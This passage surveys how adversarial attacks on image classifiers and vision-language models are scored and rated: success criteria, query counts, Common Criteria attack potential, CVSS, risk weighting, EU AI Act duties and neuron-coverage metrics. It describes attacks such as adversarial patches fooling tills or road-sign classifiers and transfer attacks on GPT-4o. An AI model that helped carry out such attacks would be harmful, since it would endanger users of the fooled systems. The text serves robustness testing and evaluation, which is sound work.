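A vision-language model takes an image and answers in words, so there may be no single correct output. Some tasks still allow a strict rule for when an attack succeeds. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) counts an attack on image search as successful if a correct match drops out of the top k results. For models that locate a described object, an attack succeeds if the regions the model finds before and after it have an IoU below 0.5.

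Free-form captions are harder to score because two correct captions may share few words. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) therefore uses a second vision-language model to judge whether a caption still fits the original image. This second model is not given the attacked image, which might fool it too, and its architecture differs from that of the model under attack.

Other attacks try to make the model describe a particular target image. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), the attacked model captions both the altered image and the target image, and the attack succeeds if a judge scores the captions' similarity at 0.3 or higher. *PhysPatch* (2025), which tests patches against driving models that answer in text, uses thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7 in two experiments. At 0.7, the model must also choose an action explicitly because of the attacker's target. The same output could therefore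 count as a success in one paper and a failure in another.

An alternative is to count keywords. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) assigns words such as "kid, eating, cake" to each target image and reports three levels of success, from one matching keyword to all of them. The caption "a child at a table" would pass at the lowest level although it mentions no cake. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025) gives these results for one attack on GPT-4o:

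| Keywords that must match | At least one | At least two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 92.0% | 76.0% | 27.0% |

Either 92% or 27% would be an accurate headline figure. The ranking of the attacks can also change from one level to another. The attack proposed in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) ranks first against the newer GPT-5.4 at the loosest and strictest levels but not at the middle one.

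That paper describes keyword matching as a check that needs no judge, which is true only if a program looks for the exact words. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* and *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, GPT-4o decides whether a caption mentions or implies a keyword, so the result depends on a model's judgement. Testers can measure the effect of a lenient judge by scoring captions of the unaltered images against the same target keywords. If 15% of those captions already match one keyword, a 92% success rate for matching one keyword includes matches that the attack did not cause.

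## Attack effort, severity ratings and what standards require

Two road-sign classifiers can have the same attack success rate but differ greatly in how exposed they are. Suppose testers with full access to both succeed in 40% of their attacks on each, within an L∞ budget of 8/255. Anyone with free software could match that rate on the first classifier by submitting a few hundred altered versions of each image and reading the labels. Only an expert who has the second network's parameters and writes a new attack for its defence could get beyond 2% on that one. Far more people could attack the first classifier, so testers also need to measure how much expertise, access and querying an attack requires.

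### Queries, computing time, knowledge and access

A query is one image submitted to the model to read its output. The number of queries matters in a black-box attack because the model's operator may charge for them, limit them or notice them. At a limit of 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 5,000 takes 50 days.

An average query count can be misleading. Suppose that two attacks, R and S, need these numbers of queries on five images that the model classified correctly at first:

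| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack R | 100 | 300 | 800 | 5,000 | failed |
| Attack S | 150 | 350 | failed | failed | failed |

R needs an average of 1,550 queries over the images it breaks, and S needs only 250. But R needs fewer queries than S on both images that S breaks, and it also breaks two that S doesn't. S has the lower average only because it fails on the harder images. Success rates at a stated query limit avoid this problem. With 1,000 queries per image, R succeeds on 60% of the images and S on 40%.

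Computing time depends on the hardware, so a figure such as "two hours" means little unless the processor is named. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that small differences in computing time do not indicate robustness. Computing time is useful when it rules out some attackers, for example if one attack runs overnight on a laptop and another needs a month in a data centre.

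The knowledge and access an attacker needs differ between attacks in kind rather than amount. Knowledge ranges from black-box to white-box, and access may mean sending image files to a server, putting a sticker on a sign or changing the training data.

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, rates 20 attack techniques in *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Security Testing of AI* (2024). A table lists the knowledge each attack requires and grades its computational efficiency, its query efficiency and the quality of its adversarial examples. FGSM, for instance, has high computational and query efficiency but low quality, while the Carlini–Wagner attack has low efficiency and very high quality. Grades in words are hard to check, and some of these conflict with the report's own text. For example, the table gives the Square attack low query efficiency, but the report elsewhere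 describes its query efficiency as high.

*RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring risk, uses numbers instead. Its case study poisoned half of the training images for a classifier of German road signs. The attack took 21 steps, each a sub-goal such as choosing a backdoor or training a substitute classifier. It ran for 1,037 seconds on a desktop computer, including training, and used 9% of the processor and about 8.1 gigabytes of graphics memory. The framework keeps time, memory and steps separate because they have no common unit. None of them measures how hard it would be to gain control of half the training images, which could be the main obstacle.

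*RMF* combines the damage into one number by subtracting each of four scores under attack from 1 and adding the results. The scores were 0.06 for accuracy, 0.02 for average precision, 0.02 for average recall and 0.01 for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. That makes 0.94 + 0.98 + 0.98 + 0.99 = 3.89, but the paper reports 4.62. The stated rule cannot produce a total above 4, because each of the four results is at most 1.

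### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international framework under which laboratories evaluate the security of IT products. Their evaluation manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), uses "attack potential" to describe how capable an attacker must be to exploit a vulnerability. The laboratory rates five factors:

- elapsed time
- expertise
- knowledge of the product
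- window of opportunity, meaning the access the attacker needs
- equipment

It gives each factor points and adds them up. The total places the attack in one of four bands: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High.

The following example is invented, and so are its points and bands, which are not those of the Common Criteria. Each factor gets 0 to 4 points. A total of 0–5 is Basic, 6–10 Enhanced-Basic, 11–15 Moderate and 16–20 High. A thief puts a printed patch on a bottle of whisky so that an automatic till recognises it as lemonade. One thief designs the patch, and another downloads the finished design after somebody has published it:

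| Factor | Designing the patch | Points | Copying the patch | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Three weeks | 2 | One afternoon | 0 |
| Expertise | Specialist in attacks on neural networks | 3 | None | 0 |
| Knowledge | The network's secret parameters | 4 | None | 0 |
| Opportunity | A few unobserved minutes in the shop | 1 | The same | 1 |
| Equipment | Rented graphics processors and a printer | 1 | A printer | 0 |
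| Total | | 11 (Moderate) | | 1 (Basic) |

The patch fools the till equally often in both cases, but the evaluation result can differ. When a laboratory tests resistance to attackers with Basic potential, the product fails if such an attacker can exploit a vulnerability. The laboratory reports vulnerabilities that require a higher potential as "residual", and these do not cause a failure. The till would therefore pass before the design was published and fail afterwards. Common Criteria warns that attack tools and information on the internet can substantially raise an attacker's potential, so a rating needs to include the date it was made.

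Adding points can also hide a barrier that no attacker can get past. An attack that needs the secret parameters but is otherwise trivial scores 4 on the invented scale and counts as Basic, even though nobody can carry it out without the parameters. A table avoids this only if such a barrier is worth enough points to determine the band by itself.

The five factors do not include the success rate. The manual lets evaluators show by analysis that an attack is likely to succeed after a certain number of tries, so a low success rate is counted as the extra time and opportunity the attack needs. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% chance of working at least once in 20 independent attempts, but independence is a doubtful assumption for vision models. If the till recognises the whisky despite the patch, showing the same bottle to the same camera again will probably give the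 same result.

### The draft for image recognition, ISO/IEC 25959

A laboratory that follows the Common Criteria has to search public sources, including research papers, for potential vulnerabilities. For deep learning, this means a lot of reading. *ISO/IEC NP 25959 Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, a proposal for a new standard published by the British standards body BSI, counts about 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 with "adversarial attacks" in the title, but only 57 with "buffer overflow", a classic software flaw. Laboratories can skip papers whose attacks require a higher attack potential than the evaluation assumes, but the general table for rating attacks has no guidance specific to neural networks.

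The proposed standard would define an attack potential table for deep-learning image recognition. It would keep the five factors but express them in terms that researchers use, such as black-box or white-box access, hours on a graphics processor, the minimum number of queries and how imperceptible the change is. It would also explain how to match the four bands to the three assurance levels in the EU's cybersecurity law: Basic, Substantial and High. The table has been adapted to specific technologies before. For example, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), guidance from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adds access to samples of the device as a factor.

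BSI describes how the choice of attacks would depend on the risk to users:

| Risk | Example | Attacks the laboratory should focus on |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Personal use that is not critical to security | Black-box attacks with little or no knowledge of the product |
| Significant | Automatic checkout | Physical attacks that have worked in the real world |
| High | Object detection in self-driving cars | White-box attacks, including ones that break similar defences, made robust to camera angle and lighting |

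At the low level, the laboratory would also leave out attacks that train a model to generate adversarial images or patches, because the assumed attacker knows little about deep learning. That rule is risky because somebody can copy a finished patch without training anything, as the whisky example shows. At the significant level, a successful demonstration on one system is weak evidence about another, as Wang and colleagues found with FTE. The proposal also sets no minimum success rate for an attack to count as having worked, so two laboratories could agree on the attack potential and still disagree on whether the product is vulnerable.

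In June 2026, the German standards body DIN listed the project in *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* as a working draft that began on 18 September 2025. A working draft can still change considerably, and laboratories cannot yet certify a product against it.

### Severity scores made for software

A flaw found in ordinary software often gets an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list and a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score runs from 0 to 10 and is calculated from factors such as whether an attacker can work over a network and how badly the attack harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) considers what would happen if flaws in machine learning also received CVE identifiers.

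Coding errors in machine-learning software can be handled like those in any other software. A buffer overflow in the TensorFlow library, for example, gets a CVE identifier. The error is in particular lines of code, so a scanner can look up which versions contain it, and an update removes it.

Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the impact, for example by filtering inputs. Adversarial examples do not come from a particular line of code, and retraining a classifier may change which images are vulnerable without making them all safe, so adversarial training is a mitigation.

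Organisations use CVE identifiers to decide what to repair. When US government rules require agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, "known" usually means listed in the National Vulnerability Database, which accepts only entries with a CVE identifier. If the database listed adversarial examples as a vulnerability in image classifiers, an agency might have to switch its classifiers off to comply.

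It is also unclear what a CVE identifier should refer to. The CVE rules assign a single identifier to a whole communication protocol if there is no secure way to use it. An equivalent entry for image classifiers would cover nearly every product, and its single severity score could not distinguish a robust classifier from a fragile one. An identifier for each trained model would be more informative, but CVSS has no category for an attack's success rate. A patch that hides a stop sign on 9% of approaches and one that hides it on 90% could receive the same score. CVSS can still record whether an attacker needs physical access, but the success rate, perturbation budget and number of queries have to be reported alongside the score.

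### Expected damage across deployment scenarios

Attack potential and CVSS both rate one vulnerability at a time. In Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, the rating instead covers everything a model is likely to meet in use. The tester lists scenarios, estimates the average damage ρ that the model's errors would cause in each, and weights it by the scenario's probability α:

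risk = α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + … + αₙρₙ, where the weights α add up to 1

Each ρ is a "key risk indicator". One of the paper's scenarios is a city with regular fog and rain, where there is a 0.1% chance that an attacker has altered a street sign. The following error rates for two classifiers, E and F, are invented:

| Scenario | Weight | Errors of E | Errors of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 89.9% | 1% | 2% |
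| Fog or rain | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| Altered sign | 0.1% | 90% | 10% |

If every error causes 1 unit of damage, the risk is 0.899 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0149 for E and 0.0261 for F. By this measure, E is safer even though its error rate under attack is 90%, because attacks are rare and E does better in ordinary weather.

That result depends on the damage per error and the frequency of attacks, both of which are hard to know. An attacker would choose a sign that matters, such as a stop sign at a busy junction. If an error on an altered sign causes 20 units of damage, the risk is 0.0320 for E and 0.0280 for F, which reverses the ranking. If every error causes equal damage, F becomes the safer model once attackers alter more than about 1.5% of signs. Weather records can supply the weight for fog, but the frequency of attacks can change in response to a model's weaknesses. If many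 cars used E, people would have a reason to alter more signs.

Schwerdtner and colleagues store the loss for each combination of image and perturbation, so a tester can change the weights without running the model again. The tester can then easily report the risk over a range of attack frequencies instead of guessing one. Keeping the indicators separate also shows where a model fails. If a model misses pedestrians in rain, for example, the developer can check whether the training set had too few rainy images.

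They tried the method on 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using changes in brightness and contrast, shadows, rotations, random noise, rain, fog and three adversarial attacks. Training with guided complement entropy instead of the usual loss greatly improved robustness to the attacks but made little difference to the other perturbations. All three attacks relied on gradients, so gradient masking could explain part of that improvement.

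The experiment counted every change of label as equally bad, without estimating damage in any real use, and took the plain mean of all the indicators as the final risk. Schwerdtner and colleagues acknowledge that realistic damage functions and scenario distributions still have to be developed. They point out that, for a car, missing a pedestrian on the road is worse than missing one in an area where the car cannot drive.

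### What the standards and the EU AI Act require

A company that wants to show its vision model is robust might look to a standard for a metric, a pass mark and a rule for when testing is complete. The main documents are IEEE 3129-2023, the ISO/IEC 24029 series, ETSI's report on security testing, numbered TR 104 066, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act:

| Document | Metric | Pass mark | Completeness rule |
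|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 3129-2023 | Indicators for corruption and attacks | None in the public summary | None in the public summary |
| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Methods for assessing robustness | None in the published scopes | None in the published scopes |
| ETSI TR 104 066 | Several, with formulas | A goal to be set before testing | Coverage not to be used alone |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Relevant accuracy metrics, to be declared | An "appropriate" level | None |

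IEEE 3129, *Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition Service* (2023), is the closest match to vulnerability testing of image classifiers. It provides test specifications, describes threats and sets up an assessment framework, and has been an active standard since June 2023. The scope of IEEE's unfinished P3157 project includes completeness criteria.

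The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with methods. Part 1, a technical report (ISO, 2021), gives background on existing ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Part 2 (ISO, 2023) covers how to select, apply and manage formal methods, the kind of proof that a verifier produces. Part 3, still a draft, covers statistical methods. *Review of EU and international standards* (Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues, 2026), from an EU-funded project on AI in safety-critical devices, started with 886 published and draft standards and selected only Parts 1 and 2 for detailed study, as directly applicable to robustness. A developer can follow a method correctly and still find that the model is not robust, so a statement that testers "used ISO/IEC 24029" should also give the result.

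ETSI comes closest to a completeness rule. It advises against relying on coverage metrics alone because they are not sufficient to make a network more robust. To decide when to stop testing, it proposes using robustness measures, such as the CLEVER score, with a goal set before testing. ETSI's report does not specify that goal, so a developer could choose an easy one. Relying on CLEVER to decide when to stop is also risky because gradient masking can inflate the score and end testing too early.

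As worded, one coverage formula in the ETSI report counts a neuron as covered only if its activation exceeds the threshold on all the test images, so adding tests can never raise coverage. Suppose one photograph activates neurons 1 and 2 of a four-neuron network, and another activates neurons 2 and 3. Each photograph alone covers 50% of the neurons, but together they cover only neuron 2, or 25%. The usual definition counts a neuron as covered if at least one image activates it, which gives 75%.

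Article 15 is the only one of these provisions with the force of law. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article contains no perturbation budget, minimum robust accuracy or list of attacks.

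Those duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system, according to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The *Cybersecurity guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, lists ISO/IEC 27001 and 27017 among the technical references that apply for now. These standards cover information security management and cloud services, so a company could follow both without testing its vision model against attacks.

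## Coverage of a network's internal activity

When further attacks on a model find no new errors, testers may want to know whether their images left parts of the network unused. They can estimate this with several coverage criteria, which are based on the neurons' outputs.

Measures of a network's internal coverage copy statement coverage, which works well in ordinary software because tests can't reveal a bug in a line they never run. Some industries set a minimum for statement coverage. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites a European space standard, ECSS-E-ST-40C, that requires 100% statement coverage for software at two levels of criticality.

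The analogy with code coverage is weaker for neurons. A line of code either runs or doesn't, so every tester gets the same count, but a neuron outputs a number for every image, and testers must choose which numbers count as "covered". With a threshold of 1, outputs of 1.1 and 50 both count as covered, while 0.9 does not. Unlike a line of code that doesn't run, a neuron below the threshold can still affect the final label because it passes its output to the next layer, as Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) point out in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*.

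Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, identify another assumption from software testing that fails for neural networks. Software testers assume that inputs covering the same code either all pass or all fail, so one test per part of the program is enough. But an adversarial example can cover exactly the same neurons as the original photograph, yet the network labels the photograph correctly and the adversarial example wrongly.

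### Counting the outputs of three neurons

Neuron coverage, which a testing tool called DeepXplore introduced in 2017, is the share of neurons that at least one test image pushes above a threshold. Ma and colleagues wanted finer measures. They first run the training images through the network and record the lowest and highest output of each neuron. k-multisection coverage divides this range into k equal sections and counts how many of them the test images reach:

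k-multisection coverage = (sections reached, added up over all neurons) / (k × number of neurons)

Suppose a layer has three neurons, a, b and c, and the training images gave each of them outputs from 0 to 4. A tester runs three images:

| | Neuron a | Neuron b | Neuron c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| Image 2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Image 3 | 3.5 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

With a threshold of 1, images 1 and 2 activate neurons a and b, so neuron coverage is 2/3, or 67%. Image 3 activates c, which raises coverage to 100%.

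With k = 4, k-multisection coverage divides each neuron's training range into the sections 0–1, 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, which gives 12 sections for the three neurons. Images 1 and 2 together reach two sections of a, one of b and one of c, so coverage is 4/12, or 33%. Image 3 adds one section of a and one of b, which raises coverage to 6/12, or 50%. It adds no section of c because c's output of 4.6 is outside the training range.

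Boundary coverage counts the outputs that k-multisection coverage ignores. Each neuron has two outer regions, one below its training range and one above it. The three images reach one of the three neurons' six outer regions, so boundary coverage is 17%. A variant, strong neuron activation coverage, counts only the upper regions, and the images reach one of those three, or 33%.

Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that have been among the k most active in their layer for at least one image. Neuron b is the most active for images 1 and 2 and neuron c for image 3, so coverage with k = 1 is 67%. A related criterion counts the different patterns of most active neurons, and here there are two.

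The same three images therefore give 100%, 50%, 17%, 33% or 67% coverage, depending on the criterion. The settings matter as much as the choice of criterion. With a threshold of 0, image 1 alone gives 100% neuron coverage, but with a threshold of 4, all three images together give 33%. Yuan and colleagues found equally large differences on a real network, a ResNet. They measured how much the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs added to the coverage already reached by the training images. The photographs added nothing to boundary coverage but produced 10,000 new patterns of the ten most active neurons, the maximum possible.

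### Surprise coverage and Neural Coverage

Surprise coverage is based on the combined outputs of many neurons. For each test image, the tester records the outputs of a set of neurons and calculates how far they are from the outputs that the training images produced. Several formulas exist for this distance, which is called the image's surprise value. The tester then sets a maximum value, divides the range up to it into equal buckets, and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one image.

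For example, suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 in five buckets of width 2. Three images with surprise values of 0.5, 1.2 and 5.1 fill the first and third buckets, and a fourth with a value of 11 is off the scale, so coverage is 40%. If the tester extends the scale to 20 and keeps the bucket width, the same four images fill three of ten buckets, and coverage falls to 30%.

Neural Coverage (NLC), the criterion that Yuan and colleagues proposed, has no thresholds, sections or buckets. It measures how widely the outputs of a layer spread out and how strongly its neurons vary together. The spread of one neuron is its variance, the average squared distance of its outputs from their mean. The covariance of two neurons is positive if their outputs tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and 0 if there is no such tendency. For a layer with m neurons, NLC puts all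 the variances and covariances in an m × m matrix and averages their absolute values:

NLC of a layer = (1/m²) · Σ |covariance of neuron i and neuron j|, over all i and j

The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. The NLC of the whole network is the sum over its layers.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and two test images produce the outputs (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each neuron's variance is 1, and so is their covariance, which appears twice in the covariance matrix. The layer's NLC is (1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.

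### Three properties of a coverage criterion

Yuan and colleagues designed NLC to meet their own eight requirements for a good criterion. At the software engineering conference ICSE in 2026, Jinhan Kim and colleagues answered with *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*. They argue that three older properties matter more:

- Coverage never falls when tests are added. If suite Y contains every test in suite X, then coverage(X) ≤ coverage(Y).
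- Coverage does not depend on the order in which the tests run.
- Coverage has a known upper limit, so that a tester can set a goal and tell how far away it is.

Criteria that count sections or neurons have the first two properties because once an image reaches a section, that section stays covered. They have the third because the number of sections is fixed. Coverage of 100% may still be unattainable in practice, as it is for many programs.

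NLC lacks the first property. If a neuron outputs +10 for one image and −10 for another, its mean output is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two images with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5. The larger suite scores 37.5% lower even though it contains every image in the smaller one.

The covariances cause the same problem even if the variances stay constant. If two more images produce (1, −1) and (−1, 1) in the two-neuron layer above, the suite contains all four combinations of high and low outputs. Each neuron still has a variance of 1, but the covariance is now 0, so NLC falls from 1 to (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.5.

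Yuan and colleagues knew that variance can fall, and proposed to update the score only when a new image raises it. Images that would lower it are left out of the calculation. This restores the first property at the cost of the second, because the score now depends on which images come first:

| Order of the four outputs | Outputs kept | Final variance |
|---|---|---|
| +5, −5, +10, −10 | All four | 62.5 |
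| +10, −5, −10, +5 | The first three | 72.2 |
| +10, −10, +5, −5 | The first two | 100 |

To see whether this matters on real networks, Kim and colleagues computed NLC 20 times for each of six networks, shuffling the test images each time. The table shows how far the lowest of the 20 values was below the highest:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1.58% | 7.46% |
| VGG16 | 4.22% | 10.42% |
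| MobileNetV2 | 0.84% | 8.74% |

A variation of 10% could easily reverse a comparison between two suites whose scores are 5% apart, though it would not if one suite scored twice as high as the other. Testers can make the score repeatable by fixing the order of the images, but that order is arbitrary.

Neither version of NLC has the third property, because a variance can be as large as the outputs allow. Yuan and colleagues accept this and do not try to define a maximum. They advise developers to make NLC as high as they can, and suggest that behaviour is nearly fully explored once the variance stays constant or tends to fall. This is a weak rule for deciding when to stop testing, because a series of very similar images would also leave the variance constant.

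Surprise values had the same difficulty at first, because they are distances with no upper limit. Setting a largest value and dividing the range into buckets produced a criterion with all three properties, but the tester again had to choose settings. Kim and colleagues suspect a general conflict, and leave open whether a criterion can be continuous and free of settings and still have a limit. They suggest that the volume of the region the outputs occupy might at least never fall and not depend on order, though it may take a lot of computation.

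### What NLC adds up

Kim and colleagues also question whether NLC captures what its designers intended. They give two covariance matrices for a layer of three neurons, each with a variance of 4. In the first matrix, neurons 1 and 2 have a covariance of 1, and so do neurons 2 and 3. In the second, only neurons 1 and 3 vary together, with a covariance of 2. The absolute values of the entries add up to 16 in each matrix, so NLC is 16/9, or about 1.78, for both, although the neurons are related in different ways.

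Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the matrix instead, which measures the volume that the outputs spread over. It is 56 for the first matrix and 48 for the second. But it takes longer to compute, and they concede that it would not fix the other defects.

A more practical weakness of summing over layers is that the last layer dominates the total. Kim and colleagues found that it supplied more than 89% of the total on every network they measured, so a single NLC figure mostly reflects that layer. NLC was supposed to combine information from all the layers, though one could defend the result because later layers respond to more meaningful features of an image, and other researchers often pick the last layer deliberately. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting each layer separately, as software teams report coverage for each file.

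### The case for NLC

These objections concern NLC as a measure of completeness. Yuan and colleagues also had experimental reasons for proposing it, and the first was a failure of the older criteria. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs and made thousands of copies with faint random noise. They then measured how much each suite added to the coverage that the training images had already reached on a ResNet50:

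| Suite | Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | k-multisection (k = 10) | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real photographs | 2.15% | 8.89% | 1.03 |
| 10,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs | 2.52% | 40.01% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 noisy copies of 100 photographs | 4.54% | 40.50% | 0.47 |

K-multisection coverage scores noisy copies of 100 photographs more than four times as high as 10,000 different photographs. A team could therefore reach a coverage target by adding noise to a few images. NLC ranked the real photographs first, as most testers would want, on all three architectures and for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

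Their second argument comes from using coverage to steer a search for errors, which software testers call fuzzing. The program takes a photograph, changes it at random (for example by rotating, blurring or brightening it) and keeps the result only if coverage rises. Each search began with 1,000 photographs and ran for 10,000 rounds or six hours. These are the results on the ResNet50 networks, as errors found out of images kept:

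| Guidance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Patterns of most active neurons | 5,983 of 9,380 | 7,190 of 10,000 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

Searches guided by neuron coverage found fewer errors than random changes did, because the program discarded most changes for not activating a new neuron. The search guided by NLC found the most errors. On ImageNet, its errors covered 732 classes, compared with 595 for random changes, and its images looked more natural by two standard measures.

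This is the best evidence in favour of an internal criterion, and Kim and colleagues accept that this part of the work was properly designed. It shows that NLC can guide a search towards errors, which does not require the score to have an upper limit. But it is little evidence of robustness within a small perturbation budget. The program accepted a change if it altered fewer than 20% of the pixels or if no pixel value changed by 102 or more brightness steps, whereas the usual L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8.

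### Full coverage from two images

Reaching 100% coverage does not mean that few errors remain to be found. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, reached 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a very small classifier of handwritten digits, with two images. A neuron counted as covered if its activation exceeded 0, and most images pushed all of this network's neurons above that threshold. Many more images that caused suspect behaviour were found afterwards.

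LeNet-1 is an extreme case. Average coverage across it and two larger LeNet networks was 30.5% with ten random images and 98.5% with 550 images from a guided search. Sekhon also counted behaviour as suspect when several networks disagreed about an image, although the network under test is not always wrong in such cases. Still, Yuan and colleagues report that even on a larger network, a ResNet, the CIFAR-10 training images alone can bring neuron coverage to 100% at a threshold of 0.2. No test image can then raise coverage, whatever errors it causes.

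Sekhon proposed a finer criterion, which measures how many combinations of active and inactive neurons occur in groups of three, with two neurons in one layer and one in the next. The 550 images covered only 31% of these combinations. This criterion is harder to satisfy than a coarser one, but the result doesn't show that the uncovered 69% contain errors.

### Coverage and adversarial examples

Most findings in favor of coverage criteria come from adversarial examples. Ma and colleagues tested five networks with four attacks and found that their criteria distinguished adversarial images from ordinary test data. They concluded that higher coverage may indicate a better chance of finding defects. They also found that ordinary test images rarely pushed neuron activations outside the range seen in training.

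Yuan and colleagues obtained a more mixed result when they attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with PGD. The table again shows what each suite added to the coverage from the training images on a ResNet50:

| Suite | Neuron coverage | Boundary coverage | NLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 2.15% | 0% | 1.03 |
| Adversarial versions | 0.41% | 9.17% | 8.60 |

Boundary coverage and NLC rise sharply for the adversarial images, while neuron coverage falls. To find out what raised boundary coverage, Yuan and colleagues added adversarial changes to 1,000 test images but kept only those that left the network's label the same. With changes from the Carlini–Wagner attack, these harmless images added 3.33% to boundary coverage, compared with 0% for all 10,000 ordinary test images. Boundary coverage can therefore rise because images are unusual, whether or not they cause errors. NLC was 0.13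 for the harmless images, lower than for the full test set.

A coverage criterion that merely rises on adversarial images is of limited use in a vulnerability test, because the network's labels already show the tester which attacked images caused errors. Coverage would be more useful if it predicted undiscovered errors.

### Coverage and ordinary errors

Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested whether coverage predicts errors on unaltered images. They compared only test suites of equal size, because larger suites tend to have both higher coverage and more errors. For each size, they drew 60 random suites, measured each suite's coverage and counted its faults.

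Counting every misclassified image as a separate fault would overstate the number of faults, since many images fail for the same reason. Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped similar misclassified images into clusters and counted each cluster as one fault. To check the clusters, they retrained a 12-layer network on 85% of the images in a single cluster, and repeated this for ten clusters. On average, the retrained network correctly classified 67% of the remaining images from that cluster, but only 28% of the images from other clusters. The clusters are therefore a reasonable, if imperfect, stand-in for separate faults.

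The next table gives the correlation between each measure and the number of faults for that network on CIFAR-10. A value of 1 means that the two rank the 60 suites identically, and 0 means no relationship. With 60 suites, a correlation is statistically significant if it is above about 0.25 or below about -0.25.

| Images per suite | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | −0.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
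| k-multisection coverage | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| Boundary coverage | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.07 | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Top-k coverage | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Surprise coverage (distance) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Geometric diversity | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.29 |

Top-k coverage had three significant results, more than the one or two expected by chance from the 35 comparisons the study made per network across the seven coverage criteria. But the relationship disappeared at 1,000 images. Other results were mixed, with some positive and some negative. On LeNet-1, for example, boundary coverage had a correlation of −0.30 with faults for suites of 100 images and +0.32 for suites of 200.

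Geometric diversity, in the last row, measures how much the images differ, without using the tested network. A separate network turns each image into a list of features, and the measure is the volume that these lists span. Its correlation with faults was positive at every size, and between 0.26 and 0.39 on three LeNet networks. It is the most reliable measure in the study but still a weak one, since a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in how the suites rank.

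Harel-Canada and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about neuron coverage in 2020. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of that work, raising neuron coverage can produce less natural images and can correlate negatively with fault detection.

### Coverage and robustness

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared networks instead of test suites. They trained 25 classifiers of handwritten digits or CIFAR-10 images, then retrained each one separately on adversarial examples from each of three attacks, for a total of 100 networks. They measured each network's coverage on the standard test images and its robustness by two measures, the CLEVER score and a limit on how steeply the outputs can change. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

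The correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher coverage tended to be slightly less robust. At −0.29, the network with higher coverage has the lower CLEVER score in nearly two thirds of pairs. The only positive correlation, between strong neuron activation coverage and CLEVER scores on CIFAR-10, was weak.

Dong, Liu and colleagues also checked whether retraining on images that raise coverage makes a network more robust. Gains in coverage did not correlate significantly with gains in robustness for any criterion except top-k coverage on CIFAR-10, where the correlation was negative.

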